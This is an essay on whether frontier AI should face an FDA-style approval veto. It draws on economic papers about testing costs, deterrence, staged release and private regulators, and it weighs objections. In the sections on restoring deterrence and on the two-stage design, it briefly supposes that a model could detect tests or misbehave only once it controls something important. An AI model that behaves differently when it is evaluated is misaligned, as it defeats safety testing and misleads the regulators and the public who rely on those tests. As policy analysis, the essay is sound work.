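Suppose a company knows that its drug does not work. The drug may still pass a trial by luck, and the company could then sell it. Testing the drug is a profitable gamble if the chance of wrongful approval, multiplied by the profit from approval, exceeds the cost of the trial.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a $10 million trial that a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing. A company that tests a useless drug loses $5 million on average if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million on average if approval is worth $1 billion. If companies test every drug, useless drugs outnumber effective ones by 20 to one, and the trial detects 80 percent of the effective ones, then 56 percent of the approved drugs will be useless. The trial is equally strict in both cases, but companies with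 useless drugs won't run it when approval is worth only $100 million.

The cost of a clinical trial can deter a company from seeking approval for a useless drug, but an AI evaluation may cost too little to deter a developer with an unsafe model. In an invented example, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of approval, and approval is worth $2 billion. The expected payoff is $50 million, so a $60 million trial is not worth running. If an unsafe AI model has the same chance of passing a $5 million evaluation, and the developer has $10 billion at stake, the expected payoff is $250 million, or 50 times the cost of the evaluation. Nobody has measured how often an unsafe model would pass a real evaluation by luck, and the chance would be higher if the developer could make repeated attempts in private.

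The order of spending makes this worse. A drug company decides whether to gamble before it pays for the pivotal trial, usually one of its largest expenses. An AI developer has already paid for training by the time it evaluates the finished model, so only the $5 million can still deter it. Unlike a drug that does nothing, an unsafe AI model may also be very useful to customers, and the developer can often fix and retest it. The likely problem is therefore that a developer will submit a useful model with a known fault and hope the regulator misses it.

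Bates and colleagues also apply their reasoning to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the final trials cost $50 million in total. The break-even profits below follow from their figures.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Profit at which testing a placebo breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625 percent | $80 billion |
| One success at a stricter statistical standard | 0.5 percent | $10 billion |
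| One success in two trials | 4.94 percent | About $1 billion |

Very few drugs earn $80 billion, so the two-trial rule deters nearly everyone. With one trial at the usual standard, which FDA leaders announced as the default in February 2026, the break-even profit would fall to $2 billion at the same cost. But the FDA also asks for confirmatory evidence, which a placebo would be unlikely to produce. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation omits other safeguards, including lawsuits, insurers' refusal to pay much for a doubtful drug, and damage to a company's reputation.

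They also assume that the company knows whether its drug works, which it seldom does. The deterrent is weaker if the company thinks its drug might work. In the $60 million example, suppose the company thinks its drug has a 1 percent chance of working, and the trial would detect a working drug 80 percent of the time. The overall chance of approval is then about 3.3 percent, which makes the gamble worth about $65 million, so the company goes ahead.

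Companies that dislike risk, as most do, need a better chance of approval before they will spend money seeking it. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) extends the calculation to these companies. Under one standard formula for risk aversion, a company with $100 million would spend $60 million of it in pursuit of $2 billion only if its chance of approval was at least 23 percent, compared with 3 percent for a company indifferent to risk. A large AI developer, however, has little reason to be cautious about spending $5 million.

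### Restoring the deterrent

A regulator could make the tests harder to pass by luck. In the AI example, the gamble stops being profitable when an unsafe model's chance of approval falls below 1 in 2,000, because $10 billion divided by 2,000 is $5 million. Several independent tests could in principle lower the chance that far, but not if the model detects that they are all tests. The regulator could instead charge a fee of $250 million, but developers of safe models would have to pay it too.

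If investigators eventually caught half of the unsafe models that had passed, the fine after release would need to be nearly $20 billion to make the gamble unprofitable. California's law caps fines at $1 million, as does New York's for a first violation.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause can fail when they are more optimistic than everyone else, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a release has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, but the developer puts the chance at 1 percent. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million. A regulator could correct for this by charging ten times the harm, but only if it knew how optimistic the developer was, and the developer has no reason to reveal that. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, and major insurers have been trying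 to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

The threat of losing future approvals may be more practical. Anthropic released three Fable models in about half a year, so a developer caught hiding a fault would soon need the regulator's approval again. But the threat works only if the government can manage without the developer. Clark and Hadfield describe this problem with credit rating agencies, the private firms that grade the riskiness of bonds. So many financial rules relied on their ratings that the government could not credibly threaten to withdraw the agencies' official status. Government departments that use a developer's models every day might be similarly reluctant to punish it.

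Cheap testing also gives the regulator less information. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, analyse a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and can test it further, submit it or drop it. If submitting is expensive, a company that submits probably trusts its product. Even then, the regulator can deter only the worst products, and some that fall just short of its standard are still approved. The regulator would learn very little from a developer's willingness to spend $5 million on an evaluation.

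Another approach is to let the permitted release grow with the evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses a running score that starts at 1 and rises as results favour the product. The score is defined so that a worthless product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Suppose a company pays $60 million to enter a trial, and the regulator allows it to earn $300 million once the score reaches 10 and another $3 billion at 100. A company with a worthless product could then expect at most $30 million from each stage (300 ÷ 10 and 3,000 ÷ 100). That totals no more than the $60 million it paid, so it could not profit on average, whenever it chose to stop.

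For an AI model, the stages could be defined by number of customers. By the same arithmetic, a developer that had paid only $5 million would need a score of 2,000 before a $10 billion release. The method prevents companies from profiting by bluffing, but it does not limit the harm an unsafe model might do to others at an early stage.

### Good products refused or delayed

A veto can also keep a good product from people who need it. Critics of the FDA often cite beta-blockers, drugs that reduce the heart's workload. The physician William Wardell estimated that the late arrival of one, alprenolol, caused over 10,000 deaths a year in the United States. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible but point out that it lacked a rigorous statistical method, and they knew of no later study that confirmed or refuted it. In another account, the number is lower and the FDA is less to blame. Deaths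 from delay are hard to count because nobody can identify the patients a missing drug would have saved. For the same reason, officials probably face less blame for them than for approving a drug like Vioxx.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) cites an average of 12 years from a drug's first laboratory tests to FDA approval, and three to seven years for medical devices. The FDA's own review takes only about one of a drug's 12 years, and companies would do some of the testing even if no law required it. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main burden of this kind of regulation is the experiments, not the agency's decision.

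A company may also abandon a good product because it expects the regulator to keep asking for more evidence. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) considers a regulator that benefits from research but does not pay for it. When the regulator can always ask for more, it sets too high a standard, and companies give up on products that further research might have shown to be good. The regulator does best by committing in advance to a lower standard, which also benefits companies.

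They then compare this announced standard with a system in which the company decides when it has tested enough and its customers decide whether to accept the product. If research is free and delay does no harm, the announced standard is ideal, while leaving the decision to the company lets too many harmful products through. But if research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, leaving the decision to the company is often better for society.

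The result for AI depends on which of these costs is larger. Many AI tests are cheap, which favours a veto, but delay is expensive because models quickly become outdated. If Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 for a ten-month review in June 2026, it would have had two better models by November while still waiting for a decision on Fable 5. A model that earned $10 billion evenly over ten months would lose $2 billion to a two-month review, or 400 times the cost of a $5 million evaluation. The developer would recover some of this from sales of its older models, especially if competitors also had to wait. But hospitals and banks would also wait longer for a model that could find security holes in their software.

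Even a slow veto might be worth having if a wrongful approval could cause a catastrophe. With or without that risk, Henry and Ottaviani's work supports a published standard and a deadline. The American arrangement in 2026 had neither a public standard nor a commitment to accept a model that met one, so it resembled the system that they find worse for both sides.

### Conditions for a workable veto

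Carpenter and Ezell write that approval regulation is workable for drugs when a regulator can identify products and companies, measure risks, see whether companies are testing and developing products, and stop companies that evade the rules. AI met these conditions unevenly when they wrote in 2024, and it still does.

AI comes closest to meeting the condition about companies. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can do it, and a veto is easier to run with a few applicants than with thousands. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that a veto may even depend on an industry dominated by a few firms. Regulation also tends to make companies easier to supervise, because they set up departments to deal with the regulator. Large AI developers already employ people to document their safety work, but many businesses that modify those developers' models do not.

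AI products are harder to identify than drugs because the same model can come with different filters and tools. Their risks are even harder to measure. Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the most important obstacle, because drug regulators rely on large samples and well-defined harms. By 2026 testers could measure a model's hacking skill reasonably well but had no comparable measure of the chance of losing control of it.

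Regulators could spot large training runs more easily than private tests or a developer's internal use of an unreleased model. Close supervision can require many staff and detailed data. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators see hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter. The federal centre that tests AI models is tiny by comparison, although outside evaluators working inside the companies could supply some of the information regulators lack.

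Health insurers also help drug regulators with enforcement. They generally pay only for recognised products, so a company that sold an unapproved drug would struggle to find customers. Cloud companies could play a similar role in AI by refusing to run unapproved models, but anyone with suitable computers could run the models themselves. An American veto would not bind foreign developers, and Americans can already download capable models that Chinese companies have published.

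Foreign competition does not always force standards down. European countries once regulated drugs more lightly than the United States, and Carpenter and Ezell recount that Europe moved towards the American approach rather than the reverse. But a country can keep a drug out of its own pharmacies, while software crosses borders in seconds, so the drug precedent is only limited evidence that strict AI standards would survive foreign competition.

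Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of a veto, because drug regulation also developed gradually. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from the market, but the government could not block them before sale until 1938. The AI disclosure laws of 2026 could be a similar early stage, if no catastrophe comes first.

### Four designs

The most complete proposal for a veto is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the FAA's process for approving aircraft designs. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training began. The developer would describe the model, forecast how its abilities would develop and show that its security was adequate. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The regulator would check the results, then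 issue a document stating how the developer could deploy the model and what the developer had to keep doing afterwards.

*Certified Safe* borrows the best feature of the FAA's system, in which the regulator and the developer both know in advance what will count as proof. It acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for all of them. Time would also be short, because a training run may last only months, while the FAA and Boeing took two years to settle the list for the 737 MAX, a new version of a familiar aircraft. Forecasts and checks during training could reveal an unexpected jump in ability, making the regulator less likely to rely on an outdated assessment like the one the FAA used for MCAS. A developer could still secretly use a finished model internally, which *Certified Safe* lists among the main difficulties.

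A government with a veto could also require developers to prove that their models do what they advertise, in line with the AI Now Institute's reading of the FDA's history. But this would add tests for every claimed use of a general-purpose product.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a simpler veto with two stages. The regulator would either allow a model's release at once or require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it would either allow a wider release or withdraw the model. In their analysis, this veto produces the best result for society even if the regulator cannot tell what the developer privately believes about the risks. They point to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as evidence that developers will sometimes hold such trials voluntarily.

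Like the FDA's trial phases, this design exposes a few people before many. It also avoids a weakness of early drug approvals, in which companies start selling a drug and then finish the promised studies late or never. An AI developer would have to finish the trial before reaching most of its customers. However, the design assumes that the regulator can reverse a limited release, so it would not suit models whose weights are published. It also assumes that early use reveals the risk, but a model that misbehaves only when it controls something important might seem harmless with a thousand testers.

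Under Clark and Hadfield's proposal, AI companies would hire licensed private regulators, and those regulators would have to meet government targets such as a maximum accident rate. Both had ties to OpenAI when they made the proposal, and Clark later co-founded Anthropic, so the idea comes partly from the industry it would regulate.

Discussing the 737 MAX, they suggest that Boeing's internal safety unit could have been a separate company, with a goal such as making sure a typical pilot could learn to fly a new aircraft within a day. But they insist that private regulators need close supervision, which the FAA had failed to provide. A 2015 government investigation found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing manufacturing work on the agency's behalf and had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year.

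Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when companies choose and pay the firms that evaluate them. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Many top-rated securities collapsed in 2008. Clark and Hadfield cite a study of how one agency, S&P, recovered from embarrassing errors by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

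They find a more hopeful example in medical devices. Under a programme that began full operation in 2017, a manufacturer hires one approved auditor, and five countries accept the report. Officials watch some of the audits. Participation rose from 222 to 2,711 manufacturers in about 20 months, which shows that companies liked the programme but doesn't show that it made devices safer.

Private regulators suit an industry with many companies. Clark and Hadfield imagine a government overseeing five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so there might be almost as many regulators as companies, and losing one client could ruin a regulator. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that competition would be hard to sustain in such a small market. Private regulators would make more sense for the thousands of businesses that build AI into their products.

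Under the mildest option, independent bodies write standards and auditors check whether developers meet them, but no one can veto a release. Illinois's law and the White House accord already contain parts of this. It would cause little delay, and an audit report could help customers, insurers and courts. But regulated companies often supply the staff who write industry standards. Clark and Hadfield note that standards committees rely on volunteers whose employers count the work as part of their jobs.

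| Design | Borrowed from | Known failure | Does the design avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full certification | FAA approval of aircraft designs | Reliance on an outdated assessment of MCAS | Probably, if developers must report changes and test again |
| Two-stage release | FDA trial phases | Companies neglecting studies after early approval | Yes, if wider release requires a second decision |
| Licensed private regulators | FAA delegation and device audits | Boeing's pressure on its own reviewers | Partly, because reviewers would still need clients |
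| Standards and audits | FAA audits of delegated units | Slow action on known problems | No, because auditors could not stop a release |

### Objections and replies

The Cato Institute and other libertarian critics oppose an FDA for AI, commonly arguing that courts can already punish companies that cause harm. Carpenter and Ezell reply that approval and lawsuits coexist in medicine, so a country does not have to choose between them. In 2009 the Supreme Court let patients sue over a drug that the FDA had approved, although in 2008 it had largely protected the makers of certain approved medical devices from such suits. Congress would have to decide whether approval protected AI developers from lawsuits. Henry and colleagues conclude that such protection makes sense when a product benefits many people besides its buyers, because the fear of lawsuits could discourage useful research. They favour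 keeping liability when those wider benefits are small, to discourage companies from testing too many poor products.

Critics also object that a veto would protect the largest companies from competition. A $50 million approval process would add little to the cost of a $1 billion training run but could bankrupt a start-up. Carpenter and Ting give this worry some theoretical support, predicting that when testing is brief, regulators will wrongly reject more good products from smaller companies. Defenders of a veto can reply that government testers could run the required tests at public expense. They can also reply that small companies rarely train frontier models and that a high threshold would exempt those that don't. This is a good answer for companies well below the threshold but not for a new competitor about to cross it.

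Critics also see a veto as a threat to free speech. A language model produces text, and Americans do not normally need a government licence to publish. According to Clark and Hadfield, courts have accepted similar arguments from credit rating agencies, which described their ratings as opinions. A law would be easier to defend if it covered only what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, and barred officials from considering the opinions in the model's output. Releasing a model's weights is closer to ordinary publishing, so a ban on releasing them would probably face a stronger challenge.

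The FDA's rule for new human trials partly answers the objection about delay. Trials may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. If an AI regulator had a similar deadline, developers would know the longest they might have to wait, and officials could not block a model by doing nothing. But an understaffed agency might object to every difficult application to gain time, so a law would also have to require specific written reasons for each objection.

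A government could also use a veto to reward its friends or punish its critics. With a permanent veto, an administration could hold up a model until its developer agreed to an unrelated demand. Two cases give reason to worry about this. In June 2026 officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models but published no assessment of the danger. Critics also suspected that drug companies were getting faster FDA reviews in return for lower prices.

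The usual reply is that officials have already shown they can stop a release without a law for that purpose. A good law would limit that power by requiring a published standard and letting developers appeal to a court. It could also give the decision to a civilian agency whose leaders the president could not easily dismiss, although courts might not uphold that protection. These limits would help only if the law also prevented officials from bypassing them with export controls or similar powers. Otherwise, developers would face both the delays of a formal veto and the risk of a sudden order.
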